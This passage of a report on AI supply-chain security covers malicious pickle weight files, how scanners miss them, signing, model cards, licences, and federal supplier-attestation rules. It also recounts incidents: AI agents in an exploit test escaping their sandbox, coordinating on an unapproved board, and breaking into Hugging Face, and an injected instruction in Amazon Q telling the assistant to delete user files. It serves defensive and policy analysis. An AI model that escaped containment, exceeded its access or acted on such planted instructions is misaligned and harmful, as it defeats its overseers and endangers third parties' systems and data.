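Versioning lets an operator record a working combination of parts and return to it later. Programmers do this with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, but AI systems have no standard equivalent that covers models, adapters and prompts.

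Observability is an operator's ability to notice a change in behaviour and find its cause. Suppose D rebuilds the search index, edits the system prompt and tightens an output filter in the same fortnight, and the letters get worse. The servers still respond quickly and report no errors. To find the cause, D would need to tag every letter with the version of each part that produced it, which mainstream serving software doesn't do.

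An artefact is traceable if someone can list everything it came from and everything made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. It recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody could list them all because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it. Suppliers also have reasons to keep such links private, since disclosure may expose them to legal claims.

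### Weight files that can run code

A program that loads a model rebuilds it in memory from a file. Pickle, the format built into the Python programming language, does this with a list of instructions. Most of the instructions create simple objects such as numbers and lists, but some import a function by name, and others run that function on values stored in the file. Software libraries use these function calls legitimately to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a file that deletes everything on a developer's machine as soon as it loads.

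Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of their layout, with no instructions to import or run anything, so loading it only reads data. This protects the computer that loads the file but doesn't make the model safe, because the weights can still be backdoored.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%) with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, so the difference between the two percentages does not measure a decline in the use of pickle. Developers of new models seem to have largely moved to other formats, while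 many older models that people still download have not changed. Developers who convert a model to safetensors also often leave the pickle version in the repository.

Another defence is a restricted loader, which blocks any function outside a short approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, now uses one by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that this loader would reject. Some library maintainers turn the loader off so that their models will work.

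### Malicious files and scanner errors

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a scan of 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. The scan found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the total, a rate of about 1 in 2,600 for that repository. The other 40,000 came from two smaller repositories, ModelScope and Kaggle. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 malicious files among 77,974 from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025, or about 1 in 3,400. That study monitored models only while they loaded. In Ali and Case's sample, 19 of the 41 malicious models did nothing harmful until somebody used them, so the second study's lower rate may partly reflect malicious models that its method missed.

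Not every malicious file is a serious attack. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware, one of which was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they found it. The counts also don't include backdoors in the weights, which these tools don't scan for.

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs each model in a separate process and records the system calls it makes. Most scanners instead search the model file for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Of the 41 malicious models, ModelScan detected 12, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. ModelShield's own score on these models isn't informative, because the 41 are the ones it flagged.

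Two benchmarks of models already labeled as malicious or harmless allow a fairer comparison. Ali and Case used 84 malicious and 252 harmless models collected by Kellas and colleagues. Qin and colleagues built a larger set of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, partly from the same collection, and tested their own scanner, DITTO, on it.

| Scanner | Missed (Ali and Case) | False alarms (Ali and Case) | Missed (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms (Qin and colleagues) |
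|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 97.6% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2.4% | 36.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 44.0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

The results depend heavily on the test set and on how the researchers ran each tool. Fickling missed almost all the malicious models in one study and almost none in the other, but it flagged nearly every harmless model in both. ModelShield's miss rate is high partly because 23 of the 37 files it missed ran only harmless code, such as printing a message. The figures from Qin and colleagues exclude files that a scanner couldn't read, which for ModelScan were about a fifth of the total.

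DITTO has the best results, though on a benchmark its own developers assembled. It traces a pickle file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then asks a language model whether the result looks like ordinary loading. With a smaller language model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker might also hide text in the file to mislead the language model, though DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test.

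Attackers can also design files to get past scanners. Ali and Case collected 29 published variants of such files. Some replace a function on a scanner's list with a less familiar one that does the same job, some pack the file in a compressed format that the scanner can't open, and some misuse ordinary features of another framework, TensorFlow. The best of the four existing scanners caught 19 of the 29. ModelShield caught all of them, because the disguises didn't change what the files did when they ran.

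False alarms are also a problem. Ali and Case ran the four existing scanners on 10,000 models, and the scanners together flagged 565. Only eight of these were malicious, so about 99% of the alarms were false. ModelShield had found five of the eight, which suggests that its total of 41 is too low. Hugging Face shows scan results on its website. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files it had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found that none was malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a suspicious function for a legitimate purpose.

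B can avoid most of this trouble by accepting only safetensors files. If it needs a pickle model, it can load the file once on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors, record the conversion and discard the original.

### How many models have signatures

No published count gives the share of Hugging Face models that had a signature in 2025 or 2026. The nearest figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), which found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. A commit is a recorded change to a repository, and its signature identifies whoever made the change. OMS, which signs a model's files rather than commits, didn't exist in 2023.

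The few existing signatures were hard for users to check. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so downloaders could not verify commits independently and had to trust the site's "verified" label. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025), which covers code rather than models, found that 82 of 1,723 contributors to machine-learning projects (4.75%) had correctly signed commits, excluding changes made by bots or through GitHub's website. Signing is much better in some companies' own catalogues, such as NVIDIA's NGC.

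A missing signature or build record is not evidence of tampering. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four of the repositories whose records they had found incomplete. They reproduced one file exactly using only the published information. After they supplied a compiler setting and the number of bits used for each part of the model, both missing from the model cards, they reproduced seven of the eight on one common type of processor. The publisher had compressed those seven models honestly but had not recorded how. For the eighth, they could not find the right computing environment.

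### Model cards and inventories

A model card is the page on which a developer describes a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found a card for 67% of them. The median card had about 238 words. Cards tend to become shorter as developers adapt one another's models, and more of the text comes from templates. An agency would therefore probably learn less from an adapted model's card than from the original model's card.

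Cards cover some subjects better than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, its test results and the computing power it needs. Many mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations, but few described them in depth. Details of training are rarer still. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads and found that the number of processors used in training was disclosed for 7.9% of them and the training time for 3.4%. An investigator would want both figures to check whether A's account of its training was plausible.

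In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested whether Hugging Face pages contain enough information for an AIBOM. They collected 2.94 million records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. A program then gathered what it could find about each model and scored the resulting inventory out of 100.

The average score was 54, and no inventory scored above 69. Every inventory had the fields that the file format requires, such as a serial number. The program can fill in these fields by itself, and they are worth 20 points. The inventories contained only about 20% of the model card information that the scoring method covers. About 73% of them listed a licence and 39% named a dataset. None recorded how autonomously the model could act, which the G7 group also left out of its minimum elements.

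These scores measure only whether a field has an entry, so a false entry counts as much as a true one. They also depend on what one program can extract. A developer might have good unpublished records, and D could ask for them in its contract. But for a typical popular model, D can't produce a useful AIBOM from the public page alone.

### Licences, parent models and account names

A company that adapts another developer's model and passes the result on needs a licence that allows both. Permissive licences generally do, if the company keeps the licence text and the notice naming the rights holder. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 124,278 chains that each ran from a dataset to a model to an application. Only 3.2% of models and 2.3% of datasets with a permissive label included both the licence text and the notice. Applications preserved the notice of the model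 they used in 5.75% of cases. The label may still be correct when the text and notice are missing, but a company further down the chain can't show that it has met the terms.

Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive as developers adapt models, and that the new terms sometimes depart from those of the original. For example, models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tend to have descendants under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Not every change is a mistake, because some licences let developers choose new terms for their own versions. Anyone checking a model's licence should therefore trace it back to the original model instead of relying on the latest label.

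Records of a model's parentage also depend on labels. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees from tags in which uploaders name the model they started from. One tree, for IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. If an uploader leaves the tag blank or names the wrong parent, the tree will be wrong. The researchers compared models' descriptions, not their weights, and so did not measure how often the recorded parentage is false. The agency can test a single claim of parentage by comparing the two models' answers with those of unrelated models.

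A model's name on a repository is also a weak guide to its origin, because it normally combines an account name with a title. If a publisher closes its account and the repository lets someone else register the same account name, the new owner could post a different model under the old title. Any program that still requests the original model by name would then download the replacement. None of these surveys measures how often this happens. Users can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of the original model and checking the hash of anything they download later.

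## Incidents in which AI components were compromised or misdescribed

Several incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to trace a bad component from its supplier to its users. Most of these components are of kinds that the benefits agency's assistant also depends on. The incidents complement surveys of repositories, which count suspicious files but don't show what happens to the people who rely on those files.

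### A security scanner and an AI library

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets one program use models from many providers. Users install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys. The attacker probably got in through Trivy, a free program that scans software for known flaws and was part of LiteLLM's release process.

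The attack on Trivy began in late February, when intruders stole an access token from the project's automated build system. Trivy's developers disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced their credentials but missed some, as Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains. On 19 March the intruders used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also tampered with a component that runs Trivy inside other projects' builds. Users refer to this component by a version tag, which is a label that points to a particular state of the code. The intruders moved 76 of its 77 tags to malicious code, so projects that had used the same version for years began running the malware without changing anything. The malware ran before the real scan, so the results looked normal.

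Trivy's developers identified the attack after about three hours, but the altered component remained a risk for about 12 hours. On 22 March, the intruders, who had regained access, published two more malicious copies of the scanner.

A signature check could have exposed the altered tags. The intruders copied the author names, dates and messages of the original code changes, but GitHub had signed the originals and the forgeries were unsigned. GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua Security now tells users to identify the component by the full hash of the code they want. Anyone who had already done so would have kept getting the old code.

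The European Commission, one of the victims, received the malicious scanner through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the intruders obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts five days later, about unusual account activity and network traffic. By then the intruders had taken 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the content of some emails. The data related to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. An extortion group published the data on 28 March.

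The stolen data came from public websites, not an AI system. But if firm E ran the same scanner on a machine that held the keys to the benefits assistant, an intruder could copy claimants' files in the same way.

LiteLLM's developers believe the Trivy attack also gave the intruders the credentials to publish on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the intruders appear to have uploaded the two malicious versions directly, bypassing the project's release process. The malware was never in LiteLLM's public source code, so reading that code would not have revealed it.

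FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its research software, found the malware partly by luck. One of its engineers was using a code editor with an agent plugin that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes a bug that made the malware launch copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the engineer might have had no reason to investigate.

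Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its timing is probably the most reliable. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the download counts do not measure the number of victims.

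The best-known victim is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a breach, and Fortune (2026) cites unconfirmed reports that the intruders may have obtained some customers' datasets. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). A breach at a data supplier can expose AI developers that never installed the malicious package.

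Several simple checks would have protected users:

- **Fixed versions.** A lockfile that records the hash of every package would have kept the old version in place. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations simply took the latest version. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them did not restrict the version tightly enough to avoid the malware.
- **A waiting period.** PyPI suggests refusing any package less than about three days old, which would have excluded both malicious versions. The drawback is that urgent security fixes also arrive late unless users make exceptions for them.
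- **A statement of origin.** PyPI can show whether a release came from a project's usual build process. LiteLLM adopted the necessary publishing system only after the attack.

PyPI listed the hash of the malicious file, so comparing the download with that hash would not have detected the problem. The hash used for comparison has to come from an earlier trusted copy or a separate source.

LiteLLM also advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common certifications of how a company manages security (TechInformed). These assess a company's controls and don't involve inspecting each release. After the attack, LiteLLM's chief executive announced that the company would seek both certifications again and look for independent auditors to verify its compliance (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). LiteLLM's own review gave more direct evidence about its earlier releases, because staff compared each published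 file with the matching source code.

### Agent tools that changed after people trusted them

An agent tool can do harm without stealing a password, because its users have already given it permission to act. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a free package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. An independent developer had published it under Postmark's name, and the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address.

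Koi's monitoring software detected the change in behaviour, and Koi published its findings about a week after the release. The package had around 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi estimated that a few hundred organisations were using it. Nobody has established how many emails the developer received. If D had given the benefits assistant this tool, every letter sent by email could have gone to a stranger, and the claimant and caseworker would have seen nothing unusual.

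A signature would have helped little, because the developer who added the malicious line was entitled to sign the package. Testing the tool at purchase would also have missed the change, because the early versions were harmless. The agency could have caught it by checking each update before installing it, or by comparing the addresses in its outgoing mail records with the intended recipients. It could also have asked Postmark whether the package was official.

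Malicious instructions can also reach users through a large company's official product. In July 2025 an outsider used a poorly restricted access token to add code to Amazon Q, a coding assistant extension for a popular code editor. The code instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included it in an official release on 17 July, and outside researchers alerted the company about six days later. The extension had been installed nearly a million times in total. Amazon said an error in the added code had stopped it from running and that no customer lost anything.

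As in the SolarWinds attack, the supplier itself released the altered product, so checking that the file came from Amazon would not have revealed the tampering. A second person reviewing the change before release could have stopped it. The harmful part was an instruction in ordinary English, which a scanner that looks only for dangerous code might miss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest of these incidents began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test used a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off, and were supposed to get software packages only through Artifactory, an internal package store. OpenAI reports in its technical account that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the public internet. Some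 then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their exercises.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents used leaked user credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They uploaded datasets designed to make its processing servers reveal secrets and run the agents' commands. They ran code on 41 of these servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, although agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

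Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the attack to monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. This also kept stolen credentials out of other companies' systems.

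Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. It had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of the package store. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

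Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation focused on the agents' behaviour and did not audit Hugging Face's files, so it cannot settle whether any hosted model changed.

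Firm B downloaded A's model from a public repository, so it would want to know whether public models had been tampered with. Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it described as verified clean. Its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the exercises. No other customer models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

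The agents found 14 user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the site. According to OpenAI, they also modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed the change for inclusion, but the proposal was closed and the change did not reach any release. The available evidence suggests that hosted models were not altered, but it comes mostly from logs that Hugging Face examined itself. B could check A's model independently if it had recorded the model's hash before 9 July, or if A had signed the model with a key kept outside Hugging Face.

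The agents came closer to a successful substitution inside OpenAI. They got the package store to save their own container image, a packaged program with everything needed to run it, under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. A machine that requested the image by hash, or required the original publisher's signature, would have rejected the replacement.

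### A coding model with an undisclosed base

In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a widely used AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor did not mention in its announcement that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Within about a day a user noticed a model identifier containing "kimi" in data from Cursor's service and posted it online.

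Cursor then confirmed the base model and admitted that it should have named it at launch. One of its executives said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

Nobody has reported a security problem in Composer 2 as a result. The harm was that buyers lacked information they needed to decide for themselves. A customer with rules about Moonshot's models would not have known to apply them, and Cursor's customers would not have realised that a warning about a flaw in Kimi might concern them.

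A signature from Cursor would have been valid without identifying the base model. An AIBOM could have named the base model only if Cursor had filled in the lineage. A buyer who already suspected Kimi could have tried comparing the two models' answers. The customer who exposed the omission relied on a label that Cursor had accidentally left visible.

The closest government case comes from South Korea, which was paying companies to develop a national AI model. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the programme because the image-processing component of its entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The entry was competing for public funding and was not yet in government service. Developers outside the company had noticed the similarity to Qwen by comparing weights, which they could do because the weights were public. A buyer of a hosted product has to take a claim of origin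 on trust.

### Engineers in China and the US defence cloud

A supplier's description of a system can also omit who maintains it. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for about a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that supported military operations.

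The engineers could not operate the systems directly. They sent instructions to "digital escorts", US-based staff with security clearances, who typed in the commands. ProPublica found that many escorts lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful command. A foreign engineer could therefore have hidden one in a routine repair, and the escort might have entered it.

Microsoft had submitted a security plan to the Pentagon's information technology agency earlier in 2025. ProPublica obtained a copy and reported in August that the plan described escorted access for workers who had not passed the government's screening, but did not mention that any of them were foreign or worked in China. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort arrangement to the government. John Sherman, the Pentagon's former chief information officer, told ProPublica that he had not known about the arrangement and probably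 should have.

Days after the first article, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work, and official investigations followed. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers misused their access. But they had decided what to type without going through the same screening as the staff who typed it.

The benefits agency would have a similar problem if E used a foreign support team. Anyone who controlled E's machines could read claimants' letters or replace C's file, even if the file was signed when it arrived. An inventory of models and software would not show who maintains the machines. The agency would have to ask E who can give instructions to its administrators, where those people work, and whether somebody competent reviews their commands.

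### Incidents that nobody has discovered

The reported incidents involve stolen credentials, altered software, missing disclosures and poorly supervised access. There is no publicly known case of a deliberately backdoored model in a government system.

This is only weak evidence that such models are rare, because backdoors are hard to find and a government that found one might keep it secret. Investigators are more likely to find the kinds of incident described here, because a stolen key often produces unusual account activity and they can compare a poisoned package with its source code.

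Case reports also over-represent incidents in which attackers or suppliers made mistakes. In the LiteLLM case, a bug crashed an engineer's computer, and a revealing name remained in Cursor's data. More careful people would have avoided both mistakes. These cases can show how particular checks would have worked against particular failures, but not how often each kind of compromise happens or what share of attacks a given check would stop.

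### Which checks would have helped

The judgements in this table assume that somebody used the check properly. "Runtime monitoring" means watching a system's network traffic, account activity and actions while it operates.

| Case | Signature | Inventory | Scanner | Staff vetting | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | Could have exposed the altered tags, since the forged changes were unsigned | Would help users find affected systems afterwards | Trivy was itself a scanner | No help against outside intruders | Alerted the European Commission after five days |
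| LiteLLM | A required statement of origin could have blocked both versions | Would reveal copies installed by other packages | Could detect the malware, but the quarantine followed user reports | No help against stolen credentials | Could have noticed data going to an unfamiliar address |
| postmark-mcp | No help, since the developer made the change | Would help users find the tool afterwards | Koi noticed the changed behaviour after about a week | A check on the publisher could have raised doubts | Outgoing mail records could have shown the extra recipient |
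| Amazon Q | No help, since Amazon released the altered version | Would help users find the affected version | Might miss instructions in plain English | No help against an outsider | Could limit the damage if the instructions had run |
| Hugging Face | Can reveal altered models and images, but would not have stopped the break-in | Would help users find models to recheck | Could have caught the malicious datasets if it tested how the servers processed them | No help against AI agents | Alerted Hugging Face; OpenAI failed to act fully on earlier alerts |
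| Composer 2 | No help in identifying the base model | Would have named Kimi if Cursor had filled it in honestly | No help, since the model was not malware | No help | A user found the name in the service's data |
| Microsoft defence cloud | No help | No help unless it also covered maintenance staff | No help | Would have helped if it had covered the engineers in China | Escorts watched the work, but many could not judge it |

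## How earlier government rules on software suppliers performed

Governments asked suppliers for evidence of security long before they bought AI systems. The US record is especially useful because auditors have compared what some suppliers declared with what they did. The US government has also withdrawn one large scheme and suspended part of another, giving reasons each time.

### The signed updates from SolarWinds

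In December 2020 the security company FireEye investigated a break-in to its own systems and traced it to Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Intruders had been inside the systems of Orion's maker, SolarWinds, for more than a year. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Whenever SolarWinds began to build a new version of Orion, the intruders' software swapped one source file for a malicious one, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the finished update and sent it to customers.

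The SolarWinds update that carried the malware had a valid signature because SolarWinds had made the update itself, so checking the signature could not expose the malware. The malware waited up to two weeks before contacting the intruders, so a short trial before installation would probably not have revealed it either. As many as 18,000 customers downloaded the update from March 2020 onwards. The intruders used the malware to get further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

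### The attestation form and its withdrawal

President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to describe secure ways of developing software and began the process of requiring federal suppliers to follow them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued the requirement in September 2022 as memorandum M-22-18. A second memorandum, M-23-16, gave suppliers more time. In March 2024, nearly three years after the order, the White House approved the form that suppliers had to sign, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

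The form was a self-attestation in which a company declared that it built its software in protected environments, tracked the origin of its code and checked for vulnerabilities. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM but didn't have to. The form addressed the weakness that the intruders had exploited at SolarWinds, but a company that doesn't know about an intruder can sign in good faith and still ship malware. The form could have prevented such an attack only if preparing to sign it led the company to inspect its build systems and find the problem.

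On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew both memoranda. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), called the required processes "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Vought added that they had distracted agencies from setting requirements to suit their own needs and had not addressed insecure hardware. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the general federal procurement rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026).

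Each agency now decides how to check its suppliers, though it must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware. It may keep using the form and may add a contract term that requires an SBOM on request. For cloud services, Vought advises agencies to ask for an SBOM of the software actually running. For the benefits assistant, this would mean the software on E's machines, not just the package D delivered.

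The change drew criticism from the software industry, whose burden it was meant to reduce. Writing for SAFECode, a software industry group, Lipner argues in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form was not especially burdensome, since a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. One form was also valid for the whole government, whereas suppliers may now have to answer different questions from every agency. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), likewise predicts an ad hoc approach and more uncertainty for suppliers.

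Small companies may have found the form harder than SAFECode's members did. Lipner's argument also suggests that the form had a weakness. It was easy to complete partly because suppliers only had to state that they followed the practices, without sending documents to prove it.

Neither Vought nor Lipner says how many forms and SBOMs agencies received, or how often staff used one to question or reject a product. Those figures would be the most direct evidence of whether the requirement worked. Without them, Vought can fairly call the requirement unproven, but its withdrawal does not show that it failed.

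### How agencies managed supply-chain risk themselves

The new policy relies on agencies to design good checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had examined how well they did this in a report published the month FireEye discovered the SolarWinds attack. It looked for seven basic practices at 23 civilian agencies, including a process for reviewing potential suppliers. None of the agencies had fully implemented all seven, and 14 had implemented none.

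MeriTalk reported that the most widely used supply-chain practice was in place at only six agencies, and each of the others was in place at three or fewer. The practices included senior oversight, an agency-wide strategy and procedures for detecting compromised products before use. Many agencies said they were waiting for federal guidance, although NIST had published some in 2015.

In May 2023 GAO reported that the Department of Defense was further ahead, having fully implemented four of the seven practices and partly implemented the other three. The department still had to finish its strategy and set up processes for reviewing suppliers and detecting counterfeits.

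These reviews count the procedures agencies had in place and don't measure whether those procedures prevented attacks. An agency with all seven practices could still have installed the malicious Orion update, since it came from an established supplier and had a valid signature. The 2020 figures are also too old to show what civilian agencies can do now. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that an agency will develop good checks just because a memorandum makes it responsible for them.

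### What auditors found when contractors assessed themselves

Self-attestation has been used for longer in defence, and its results there have been better measured. By 2017, defence contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements. At first, they only had to declare that they met the standard.

Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects the results:

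| Year | Who was examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nine contractors | They did not meet many of the requirements, including some of the most basic |
| 2022 | 117 contractors | Auditors found hundreds of unmet requirements |
| 2022 | 300 contractors, in a survey | 70% claimed compliance, but 13% met the minimum |

The audits are stronger evidence than the survey because someone other than the contractor checked compliance. If auditors tested all 117 contractors against all 110 requirements, there were nearly 13,000 requirements to meet in total, so a few hundred failures would be a small share. A small share can still matter, since an intruder may need only one missing control.

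Government staff were part of the problem. Schoemaker cites a 2019 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that officials had failed to mark sensitive documents properly or verify the security of contractors' networks. The department introduced instructions and annual training for its staff only in 2020, three years after the rules became mandatory for contractors. In 2023 the inspector general found that staff did not consistently complete the training.

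More recent surveys suggest that contractors' confidence is still a poor guide to their compliance. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026 while contractors doubted their accuracy. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two surveys with a similar pattern. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind those two surveys, sell products and services that help contractors comply.

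### The Pentagon's move to outside assessors

The Department of Defense wanted outsiders to check these declarations. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) tests whether contractors meet the NIST standard. Contractors assess themselves, hire an accredited private assessor, or are assessed by government staff, depending on the information they handle. Congress has chosen CMMC as a basis for security rules on AI.

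| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | Congress orders a cybersecurity framework for contractors in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 |
| 2020 | The department sets up CMMC |
| November 2021 | It announces a simpler version after complaints from industry |
| December 2023 | It proposes the rule for the revised programme |
| December 2024 | The final rule takes effect |
| 10 November 2025 | Phase 1 begins, mainly with self-assessments |
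| 13 July 2026 | The department suspends Phase 2 |
| 10 November 2026 | Original date for Phase 2, with wider use of outside assessors |

The first design would have required outside assessments of 221,286 suppliers. Schoemaker reports that the revision reduced the number to 78,085. The department estimated that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000. For some 80,000 companies, the difference is about $1.8 billion a year. These figures do not include the cost of the security measures themselves.

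In March 2026, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that factors outside the Department of War's control could impede the CMMC programme. The department suspended Phase 2 four months later. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) said compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the estimated cost to small businesses at over $7 billion.

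Under the suspension, the department told its staff to remove requirements for outside and government certification from solicitations and existing contracts (Byte Back, 2026). Suppliers must still protect information and complete self-assessments, and the government still carries out some assessments of its own.

Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises a Federal News Network investigation into 997 responses to the department's request for comments, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about the cost of software licences, specialised systems and documentation, and about uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to assessors' fees. Most of these expenses come from meeting or documenting requirements that contractors had already promised to meet, and a company that had met them would already have paid much of the cost. Suspending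 outside assessment therefore saves less than the total cost of compliance.

### Whether there were too few assessors

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also blamed "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) disputes this. Summit 7, which sells compliance services, counted 1,717 certificates for Level 2, the level that covers the NIST standard, including 279 issued in the previous month. It estimated that assessors could have issued more than 2,900 in total if enough contractors had been ready.

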